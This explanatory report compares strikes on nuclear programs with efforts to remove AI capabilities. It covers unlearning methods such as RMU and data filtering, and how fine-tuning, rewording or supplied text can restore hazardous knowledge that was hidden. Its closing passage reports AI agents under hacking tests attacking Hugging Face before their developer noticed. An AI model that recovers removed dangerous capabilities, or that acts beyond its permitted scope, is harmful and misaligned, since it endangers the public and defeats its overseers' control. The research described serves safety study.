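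Some of the skill is still tacit. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) can read the published papers and study other companies' open models, yet they use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so the papers evidently leave a lot out. Companies also pay heavily to poach one another's researchers, which would make less sense if everything those researchers knew were in print. The part most at risk of being lost is probably the experience of keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months, because few teams have done it. If everyone stopped for 15 years, a new team might have to relearn it by trial and error. By then, however, better methods might have made such large runs unnecessary for the capability.

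Nuclear designers also had no tool that could answer questions about how to build a weapon the way an AI model can answer questions about how to build another model. A newcomer with a capable open-weight model can ask it why a training run failed and have it rewrite the program, getting some of the help an experienced colleague would otherwise give. In April 2026, Ho thought leading companies' gains from using AI in their own research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and he expected this to change within a few years. If AI systems come to do most of the research, human researchers may get out of practice, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected of weapons designers. The know-how would then be mostly in the models' weights. Destroying every copy of those weights would set the field back further than it would today, but if a copy survived, anyone who had it could recover the know-how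 by loading it.

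## How long did the effects of attacks on weapons programs last?

No government has openly tried to destroy a rival's AI capability, but several have bombed or sabotaged nuclear programs, and inspectors have dismantled others. In most of these cases, it's now fairly clear what survived and what the targeted government did afterward. It's harder to establish what that government would have done without the attack, and most scholarly disagreement is about this question.

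Attackers have usually targeted the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. A country can make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel. It can also enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the rare isotope U-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in high-speed centrifuges. Both methods need large, distinctive equipment, which is easier to find than the offices where people design the bomb.

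### Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets bombed and wrecked Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that hadn't started up yet. Iraq never rebuilt it. Iraq still had its scientists, oil money and some highly enriched reactor fuel from France.

Iraq's Osirak reactor never returned after Israel bombed it, but the country's effort to build a bomb grew. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources to show that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons program. Saddam Hussein increased both the number of scientists and the funding tenfold at the nuclear center at Tuwaitha, where the reactor had stood, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. By 1987, Iraq was working on the weapon itself. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes and disputes a claim by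 Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots and later the head of Israeli military intelligence, that neither Iraq's program nor Syria's, which Israel bombed in 2007, ever fully resumed.

The raid left Iraq without the reactor, so it had to enrich uranium, a slower and technically harder route. The program was also grossly inefficient. Even so, Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the raid.

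Whether that decade counts as a gain depends on what would have happened at Osirak without the raid. Skeptics point out that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that illegal production would probably have led France to cut off the fuel. To use invented dates, suppose that Iraq was heading for a uranium bomb in 1993 after the raid. If Osirak would have given it a plutonium bomb in 1987, the raid delayed the bomb by six years. But if Osirak would never have produced a bomb, and a later program would have produced one only in 2000, the raid sped up the bomb by seven years. Iraq's actions after the 1981 raid can't settle which scenario is closer to the truth.

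The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses Osirak as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. The Modern War Institute adds that the program might have produced a bomb if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait in 1990, which gave an American-led coalition a reason to attack the program again.

When the coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors who entered the country after the war found more than twenty. The coalition controlled the sky for six weeks but left some sites unbombed because it didn't know about them.

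### Syria's reactor, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. American intelligence later identified it as a nearly finished plutonium reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, cleared away the wreckage and put up another building on the site. Its engineers kept whatever they had learned, and inspectors never got a full account of the fuel the reactor would have needed. As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried to build another reactor.

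Syria had fewer scientists than Iraq, much less money, and a supplier whose secret project had just been exposed. Israel also said nothing official about the raid for more than a decade, so President Bashar al-Assad could pretend he had nothing to avenge or replace. Either Syria's weaker position or Israel's silence could explain why Syria gave up after being attacked, whereas Iraq had tried harder.

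Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State group later seized the area around the site. The raid can take most of the credit for the first four years without a reactor. After that, it's unclear how much credit belongs to the raid, because the war might have stopped the project anyway. (An intact reactor might also have fallen into the group's hands, which would have been a much worse outcome than delay.)

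### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

The estimate that Stuxnet affected about 11% of Iran's centrifuges comes from inspectors' counts, which suggested that Iran had replaced roughly 1,000 of its 9,000 machines in late 2009 and early 2010. Some of these may have been ordinary breakdowns, because the centrifuges were an old, unreliable design and Iran normally had to replace up to a tenth of them in a year.

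Officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. Skeptics replied that Natanz kept producing enriched uranium throughout. The official estimate may cover more than the broken machines, such as the months engineers spent looking for faults in working equipment, but outsiders can't check it. Iran kept its uranium, most of its centrifuges and the workshops that made them. It replaced the broken machines within months, and by 2013 it had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, twice as many as before the attack.

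### Iran after June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. According to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reports in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that of the 22 facilities Iran had declared to it, the attacks affected seven that had contained nuclear material and did not affect 13.

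Iran's stock of enriched uranium probably survived, although the bombs destroyed the plants that had spent years producing it. The IAEA estimated that the stock included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% on the day the attacks began. At 60%, centrifuges have already done nearly all of the separation needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90%. Natural uranium contains about 140 unwanted atoms for every atom of U-235, and at 60% fewer than one of those 140 is left. With further enrichment, the stock would be enough for about 10 bombs.

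Estimates of the damage have changed several times. President Trump immediately said that the strikes had obliterated Iran's program. The first American damage assessment to reach the press put the setback at only a few months, according to *İran'ın nükleer tesislerinde hareketlilik! Uydu görüntüleri ipuçlarını verdi* in the Turkish newspaper Star. In July 2025, the Pentagon estimated it at one to two years. By May 2026, according to The Straits Times, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from three to six months before the strikes.

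These figures may be compatible. Rebuilding three enrichment plants could well take years, while making one bomb from uranium already enriched to 60% might require only a small number of surviving centrifuges and none of the plants. The intelligence estimates imply that the strikes added three to nine months to the time needed to make one bomb, or about six months if both estimates are taken at their midpoints.

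The estimates also start from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, and none of the agencies has announced that Iran has made that decision. By late November 2026, 17 months had passed without an Iranian bomb, longer than the agencies' upper estimate. That would be strong evidence of a lasting effect if Iran had been trying to build one throughout. American intelligence and the IAEA say Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts believe it secretly kept parts of the program going.

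### More bombing, no more delay

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. In satellite pictures, the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. After two months of this second war, the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed since the previous summer. American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets, and some analysts told Reuters that few major nuclear targets remained that were easy and safe to destroy. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the Iranian program, said the uranium was probably in deep underground sites that American bombs could not reach.

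It's hard to judge how quickly Iran could rebuild its nuclear sites, because it has put missile facilities first. *Iran is at work on missile and nuclear sites, satellite images show*, a New York Times analysis published in The Spokesman-Review in February 2026, covered about two dozen sites hit the previous June. Iran had repaired several missile facilities within months, and one expert believed that its largest solid-fuel missile plant was already working again. It had made only partial repairs at the main nuclear sites. Given how quickly it repaired the missile facilities, Iran might have made more progress at Natanz if it had wanted to.

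Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the facilities damaged in either year, as NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports. Earlier that year, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress something similar about the enrichment program.

Yet The Indian Express' *Is Iran rebuilding it's nuclear facilities razed by US* (2026) describes pictures from June and July that show cranes and fresh concrete at Taleghan 2, an underground site in a military complex. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group, analyzed the pictures and concluded Iran had begun permanent repairs. Analysts believe the site houses equipment for nuclear weapons research. It isn't among the 22 facilities Iran has declared, so Grossi may not have been counting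 it.

Iran is also building at a site that nobody has bombed. According to Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies found more construction at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, in 2026 than in any earlier year. The site lies under so much granite that even America's largest conventional bunker-busting bomb might not destroy it. The analysts saw no sign of uranium enrichment there and couldn't confirm an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges to the site.

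Because of the attacks, outsiders also lost most of their knowledge of the program and their best means of finding out how far it had been set back. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected sites in Iran almost every day and had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg of uranium closest to weapons grade. Since then, its inspectors have visited the Bushehr power plant but none of the bombed sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the agency still couldn't say where the material was or what state it was in. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material since June* (2026) notes that the agency has also never inspected another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran told it about shortly before the first war.

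The delay could be longer than the agencies think. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, says this makes it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. He told Reuters that bombs can't destroy knowledge, but "know-how certainly can be destroyed." MacKenzie and Spinardi drew a similar distinction between written and tacit knowledge. If Albright is right, Iran might have enough uranium for a bomb within months and still need much longer to build a reliable one.

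### Programs that inspectors dismantled

Iraq's nuclear program ended under inspection. After the 1991 war, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors, who stayed until 1998, blew up buildings, destroyed equipment and sent the highly enriched uranium abroad. American-led investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had abandoned the program in 1991 and hadn't seriously tried to restart it. Its ability to do so had declined as staff left and sanctions limited what it could buy.

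By that measure, the removal lasted at least 12 years. It took seven years of inspections, a longer period of sanctions and the threat of more bombing, so it was not the result of a single intervention. Iraq had hidden so much before 1991, and cooperated so grudgingly afterward, that the United States was not convinced the weapons were gone and invaded in 2003 partly to remove them.

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program by agreement in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States. It had bought centrifuges, uranium gas and drawings of a warhead from the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. American aircraft flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee within weeks, and Libya never restarted the program. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli analysis of the raids on Iraq and Syria, cites Libya as an example of less drastic solutions that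 may appear if a government waits. But Libya was an easy case because it had never got most of the centrifuges working and had little practical skill to lose.

The drawings were harder to deal with than the machines. Investigators later found digital designs for a more compact warhead on computers belonging to members of Khan's network in Switzerland. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but nobody could establish who else had copies.

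Syria's chemical disarmament is the clearest case of a removal that was nearly complete and still failed. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, Syria accepted a Russian and American plan to disarm. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Less than three years later, in April 2017, Syria's air force dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. International investigators found that this sarin contained chemical markers matching Syria's stockpile. Assad's government had either kept some of its ingredients or made more by the same process.

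After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors back in. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which had overseen the original removal, then said that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in the program. The removal had probably made another attack on the scale of 2013 much harder, but the little that remained was enough for smaller ones. In Libya, too, after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, his successors found shells filled with mustard gas that he had never declared.

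Iran also accepted limits under a 2015 agreement, shipping out nearly all of its enriched uranium and putting about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. That gain was at least as large as the one from the 2025 strikes, although the estimates for the strikes also include the time needed to build the bomb. The gain lasted only as long as the agreement did. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

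### What studies of many attacks can tell

In *Attacking the Atom*, the political scientists Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded that attacks had delayed some nuclear programs, but that the conditions that helped past attackers were becoming less common. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal *International Security*, is more pessimistic, arguing that a limited attack may halt a program temporarily but can also drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

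There is little data for statistical analysis. States have attacked nuclear facilities little more than a dozen times since 1941, and several of those attacks hit the same target. Iranian jets damaged Osirak eight months before Israel destroyed it, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s. Bushehr didn't produce electricity until 2011, but a revolution, a long war and the loss of its German builder would have delayed it badly even without the bombing. With so few programs, reclassifying one from "success" to "failure" can change the overall result.

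States also don't choose their targets at random. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that attacks were more likely when a government believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Governments seen as threatening in these ways probably also want the bomb more than most.

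The way attackers choose targets can bias a comparison between attacked programs and others. Suppose a determined government needs 10 years to build a bomb, a half-hearted one needs 20, and an attack always adds two. If attackers hit only the determined governments, the attacked programs take 12 years and the others take 20. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that attacks speed programs up by eight years. The bias can also make attacks seem more effective than they are. If attackers prefer fragile programs, such as one that depends on a single foreign-built reactor, many of their targets would have failed anyway.

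A better comparison is with cases in which a government considered an attack and decided against it. The United States considered striking China's program in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, and both countries later tested a bomb. Israel attacked the programs in Iraq and Syria, and neither country ever got one. This suggests that attacks can work, but China and North Korea were also much harder targets, and it's far from clear that air raids would have stopped them.

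Wars also interrupted Iraq's and Syria's programs before they could recover fully. The Iraqi case shows that recovery from the Osirak raid would have taken at least 10 years, but gives little evidence of how much longer. Counting the 1981 raid as a permanent success would credit it with the results of the 1991 war and the inspections that followed.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The nuclear cases probably make a one-time attack on AI look more durable than it would be. Fissile material is scarce and slow to make, and nobody can copy it. A bomb takes roughly 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which must then be enriched further, so if someone destroyed 90% of Iran's 440.9 kg, the rest would be enough for one bomb instead of ten. If someone destroyed 90% of the copies of a model's weights, the owner could restore them from the remaining copies in an afternoon. Amazon customers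 in the Gulf did much the same when they used backups to move their services out of damaged data centers.

The amount of uranium a bomb needs also hardly changes over time. Iraq in 1990 needed about as much as the United States had needed in 1945 for the same kind of weapon. An attacker who removed half of a country's material could expect that loss to matter just as much five years later. In AI, by contrast, better methods make the surviving hardware more useful every year, even if the owner never buys another chip.

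Israel also had to worry about only one country at a time. No company and few other governments in the region were trying to build a plutonium reactor, so T_elsewhere in the earlier formula was long or irrelevant, and the attackers could concentrate on T_rebuild. AI has many developers and hundreds of millions of customers, and the chips that might run a dangerous model also handle ordinary business. A supplier can refuse to sell a country a second reactor without much harm to anyone else, but it is much harder to cut off chips that banks and hospitals also use.

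The comparison looks better for an attacker when the target is the production of new chips. Iran makes its own centrifuges, in workshops that the IAEA hasn't been able to monitor since February 2021, and could replace the ones Stuxnet broke. Leading-edge AI chips, by contrast, come from a few factories, which all depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest features. A country that lost access to those factories might be in the position of Syria in 2007, with money and engineers but nobody to sell it a replacement. Unlike Syria, which had no second reactor, it would still have the chips it had already bought.

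Timing matters for attacks on both nuclear and AI programs. Israel bombed Osirak and the Syrian reactor before either had started up, so neither had produced any plutonium for the owner to hide. Attacking a data center before a training run begins would be similar. Iran in 2025 is closer to the case of a developer that has already finished training. The attackers destroyed the expensive enrichment plants but not the compact stock of 440 kg of uranium, which Iran may have moved. They could still try to find the uranium by looking for its containers, and American officials have considered sending troops into the tunnels at Isfahan to take it. If the troops succeeded, Iran would have that much less uranium, but troops who seized a drive holding a model's weights could not know whether other copies remained.

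## Can a capability be erased from a model itself?

Destroying a model's weights removes all its capabilities, most of which are harmless. Unlearning is a more precise alternative, in which researchers edit the weights so that the model still translates contracts and corrects grammar but no longer helps anyone make a biological weapon. It doesn't require a physical attack, but it does require the ability to change the weights, which usually only the owner has.

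### Scrambling the dangerous part

Each weight in a model contributes to many different answers, so researchers can't remove a fact by simply deleting the weights that store it. Instead, they collect a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. They then train the model a little further on both sets, a step called fine-tuning.

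Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the best-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It acts on the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as a text passes through its layers. The weights are the same for every text, whereas the activations depend on the text. Each layer passes its activations to the next, and the last layer turns them into a prediction of the next word. RMU has five steps:

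1. The researchers copy the model. They edit the copy and keep the original for comparison.
2. They choose one of the earlier layers and draw a random vector u, which is a list of random numbers with an overall length of 1. They multiply it by a constant c to make it larger. The result, c·u, is a target that stays the same from then on.
3. They run text from the forget set through the copy and measure how far its activations at that layer, a′, are from the target.
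4. They run text from the retain set through both models and measure how far the copy's activations are from the original's, a.
5. They adjust the copy's weights slightly to reduce both distances, and repeat this a few hundred times.

The quantity that the training reduces, called the loss, therefore has two parts:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖a′ − c·u‖² over the forget set

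L_retain = average of ‖a′ − a‖² over the retain set

The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance, and α sets how strongly the training protects the model's other knowledge. Suppose a layer had only two activations and the target was (60, 80). If a dangerous sentence produces (3, 1) in the copy, the forget loss is 57² + 79², or 9,490. Training might move the activations to (58, 79), which reduces the loss to 5. On a harmless sentence, the original might produce (2, 5) and the copy (2.1, 4.9), for a retain loss of 0.02. The later layers then receive almost their usual input for the harmless sentence, but large, meaningless numbers for the dangerous one. The edited model tends to answer dangerous questions with gibberish.

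### What the edited models could still answer

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues wrote the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous details but safe enough to publish. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows percentage scores before and after RMU. The last column is MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects.

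| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (7 billion weights) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B (34 billion weights) | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

If a model can answer some questions and picks at random on the rest, a score of 63.7% means that it can answer about 52% of the questions, and 31.2% means that it can answer about 8%. By the same calculation, Zephyr-7B could answer only about a quarter of the cybersecurity questions before the edit, so there was much less to remove. Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. It scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after the edit, which suggests that the public test is a reasonable substitute.

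RMU also removed knowledge the researchers wanted to keep. Scores in introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The retain set was general encyclopedia text, so nothing in the training distinguished ordinary virology from dangerous virology. When the researchers tried the method on law, scores on international and professional law fell from 56.7% to 27.8% as intended, but scores on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model.

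### Hidden or absent

A model that fails a test may lack the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge in its weights but not use it in its answers. The unlearning method RMU changes the weights of only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

Their own checks gave mixed results. They trained a linear probe, a simple program for reading the right answer from the model's activations, and it did barely better than guessing. This is weak evidence of removal, because RMU scrambles those activations. An automated search for prompts that defeat safeguards got an answer out of the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish out of the edited version after 2,500. However, when they fine-tuned an edited 7-billion-weight model on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance came back.

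Recovery after fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because training on the forget set may teach the material again. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, largely avoided this problem by fine-tuning edited models on unrelated data, which can't have taught them any dangerous biology, and performance still returned almost completely. Even without further training, rewording a question or putting five solved examples before it could sometimes raise accuracy on unlearned material more than tenfold.

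Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They apply unlearning to a set of independent facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrain the model on most of them and question it about the rest. Knowing when a treaty was signed doesn't help the model guess when an unrelated war began, so if it can answer these questions, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

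They also give an exact definition of removal. Let θ be the weights after the original training, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the correct answer to a question. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and developers had trained and edited the model in the same way, the edited weights should not differ in any predictable way. No one can calculate this directly for a large network, so the retraining test serves as an estimate.

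Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Besides RMU, they tried training the model on wrong answers, and a method called gradient difference, which makes its predictions worse on the forget set while protecting them on the retain set. They looked at edits that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material, and calculated a recovery rate:

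recovery rate = (edited model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining)

For facts the model had learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the edited model would score at least 70%. The rate slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone would score 25%, which is a rate of 31%. After correcting for guessing, the edited model in this example would still have recovered more than four-fifths of the knowledge.

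The result was different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning it shortly before the unlearning. After unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what complete removal would give, but it stayed high with RMU. This suggests that recently taught facts are easier to remove than facts from pre-training. Tests that teach a model new facts and then erase them may therefore overstate how well unlearning removes dangerous knowledge learned in pre-training.

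As a check, the researchers deliberately hid birthdays in a model by training half of its layers to store the dates and the other half to suppress them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. A high recovery rate shows that the knowledge was still present. But the test can miss knowledge if an edit hides each fact in a different part of the network, so a low rate doesn't prove that the knowledge was absent.

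### Leaving the knowledge out

If post-training edits mostly hide what a model learned in pre-training, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed dual-use biology from the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They first searched every document for a list of technical terms. About 8% of the documents contained two or more, and the strictest filter discarded them all. In a less strict version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

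The filtered models scored no better than guessing on questions that didn't show them the possible answers, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions right, so they also used a version without the easily guessed ones. Adding documents with deliberately false biology didn't clearly help, and often raised the models' scores.

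The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't change their scores on dangerous biology. Fine-tuning on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that, like RMU, scrambles activations.

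This is the best published evidence that a developer can make some knowledge absent from a model and not just hidden, but the attack was small. Pre-training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which might cost around $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues say an attacker who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training material, because experts would have to write or select it, and dangerous material would be harder to get than the relatively harmless papers used in the experiment.

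A model can also use knowledge that isn't in its weights. The researchers had a version of Claude write 1,000 biology questions whose answers appeared in the summaries of scientific papers. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied text together. An AI agent with a search engine could presumably find many such texts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine directly, so the model might add little. That is less reassuring if the danger lies in combining facts from 200 papers into a plan rather than in the facts themselves.

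### Cheaper ways to keep it out

To apply filtering to a model that already exists, the developer would have to train it again. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, started with ordinary unlearning and then trained a new network, with random initial weights, on the edited model's outputs. Competitors can use this technique, called distillation, to copy a model's skills, but here the aim is to leave one out. Because the new network learns only from the edited model's outputs, it cannot pick up knowledge that remains in the old weights but never affects an output.

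They tested this on arithmetic and on removing Korean from a model trained on Korean and English. O'Brien and colleagues describe the conclusions as similar to their own, but note that the models had at most 500 million weights and faced at most 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. The saving was also limited in these experiments, because the new network trained for as many steps as the original.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, selective gradient masking. The developer sets aside some of the model's weights before training, lets text labeled as dangerous change only those weights, and later erases them. In tests with two languages and with biology articles from Wikipedia, this removed unwanted knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge than data filtering caused. The removal also held up against fine-tuning meant to undo it.

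Selective gradient masking tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. When a filter misses a document, the whole model trains on it. With selective gradient masking, little of the information in missed documents ended up outside the designated weights, at least in the small artificial experiment where the researchers measured it. But the method takes more computing to reach the same general ability, and a company competing to release the strongest model might not want to pay for that.

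### Results in 2026

Later work hasn't made ordinary unlearning secure. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports tests of many well-known methods on WMDP's biology questions. Some slowed relearning when the attacker changed the weights in small steps, but none prevented it once the researchers tried enough step sizes. A defense can therefore look strong simply because its designers tested it with a poor attack setting, while a real attacker would keep trying others.

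In May, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) said the reason for this weakness was still poorly understood. A July survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), cites a finding that fine-tuning a model edited with RMU on as few as 10 unrelated examples restores most of its hazardous capabilities. The survey also partly explains why edits made with another common method, negative preference optimization (NPO), are easily undone. NPO leaves the model's weights in a very narrow range that keeps the knowledge suppressed, so even a small change to the weights is enough to bring it back. Several newer methods try to find a wider range, so that the weights can change somewhat without undoing the edit.

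*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) shows how much this can help. Its experiments used Zephyr-7B, one of the models Li and colleagues had used to test RMU. After NPO, the model answered about 26% of the biology questions correctly, almost the same as guessing. Retraining on just 60 examples raised this to 63%, roughly what Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. With an added protection called BECON, the same 60 examples raised it only to 36%. That is a large improvement, but part of the knowledge still returned, and retraining on 60 examples is a far weaker attack than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

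Other researchers have tried to remove more dangerous knowledge with less damage to the model's other abilities. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) gives lower WMDP scores than RMU on models of 8 billion and 34 billion weights, with slightly better general knowledge. Such scores are useful to a company that keeps its weights private and controls what customers can do with the model, but they give little indication of what someone with a copy of the weights could recover.

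All these models are small by current standards. Kimi K2, with about a trillion weights, is roughly 145 times as large as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. A larger model might infer missing facts from related ones that the filter left in, or need fewer examples to learn them. Nobody has published an experiment like *Deep Ignorance* on a model near that size.

### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

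O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. A developer can remove most of the articles on a particular virus and still keep almost all of the training data. Filtering has been less successful against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. The researchers tested models that another group had trained without toxic material and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A possible explanation is that being abusive doesn't require any particular fact, so there is no small set of documents to leave out.

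Programming depends on both specific facts and general ability, and examples of it appear throughout the training data. Even if a developer discarded every article about attacking computers, a model that understands how programs use memory might still find a flaw by reading the code, just as it would when asked to fix a bug. Removing that understanding would also remove the programming ability that customers pay for. Li and colleagues warn that erasing cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and they consider biology a more promising subject for unlearning.

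An edit can also target particular words instead of the dangerous knowledge. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, some methods train a model to give worse answers whenever words from the forget set appear, even in a harmless question. A hospital that asks about a virus by name might then get nonsense, while someone who describes the virus without naming it might still get an answer.

Researchers don't have a good way to tell whether a skill is hidden or absent. Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that are independent of one another, and they say programming can't be divided into such facts. Practice with one kind of program helps with others, so if an edited model improved after coding exercises, nobody could tell whether it had recovered the skill or learned it again. Deeb and Roger had to remove the skill-based questions from WMDP before using it.

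The capabilities that worry strategists most, automated AI research and advanced cyberattack, are mainly skills, and both depend heavily on programming. Most of the encouraging experiments concern facts about biology, which are easier to remove than skills but also easier to restore, because a user can paste a page of facts into a prompt. A page of text can't supply programming skill, so if a developer did manage to remove a skill, it might stay away longer.

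### Only the edited copy

Unlearning changes one file and leaves every other copy as it was. Li and colleagues suggest offering the edited model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. This may well be sensible, but the capability would remain on the developer's computers, where a thief could take it. With selective gradient masking, the developer also has the complete model until it erases the designated weights, and it can save a copy first.

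To remove the capability from everyone, a government would also have to make the developer delete the original models and the checkpoints. Outsiders could test the edited model, but they couldn't confirm that no original remained. The digital warhead designs in Switzerland posed the same problem. The data would also remain, because documents that a developer filters out are still on the internet or in libraries, and another developer can train on them.

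Unlearning is therefore a poor form of sabotage. If hackers replaced a rival's model with an edited version on every server, the owner would probably notice when the model began to fail its usual tests, and could reload the original the same day. In the earlier formula, T_copy would be a few hours.

Filtering the training data is more useful before a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody can recall them later. If the developer filters the data first and never releases an unfiltered version, the public gets only a model that lacks the knowledge. How long that lasts depends on how much retraining it takes to restore the knowledge, and on what else people can download. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that others could compare them. This did little harm, because stronger open models were already available, but anyone who wants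 the missing biology can download the unfiltered model instead of retraining a filtered one.

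## Could one act stop an AI that has copied itself across many computers?

To get rid of an AI system, its owner normally stops running it and deletes the weights. That works as long as the owner controls every computer involved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ended on July 13, but OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI still controlled the computers on which the agents ran, so it could contain them there.

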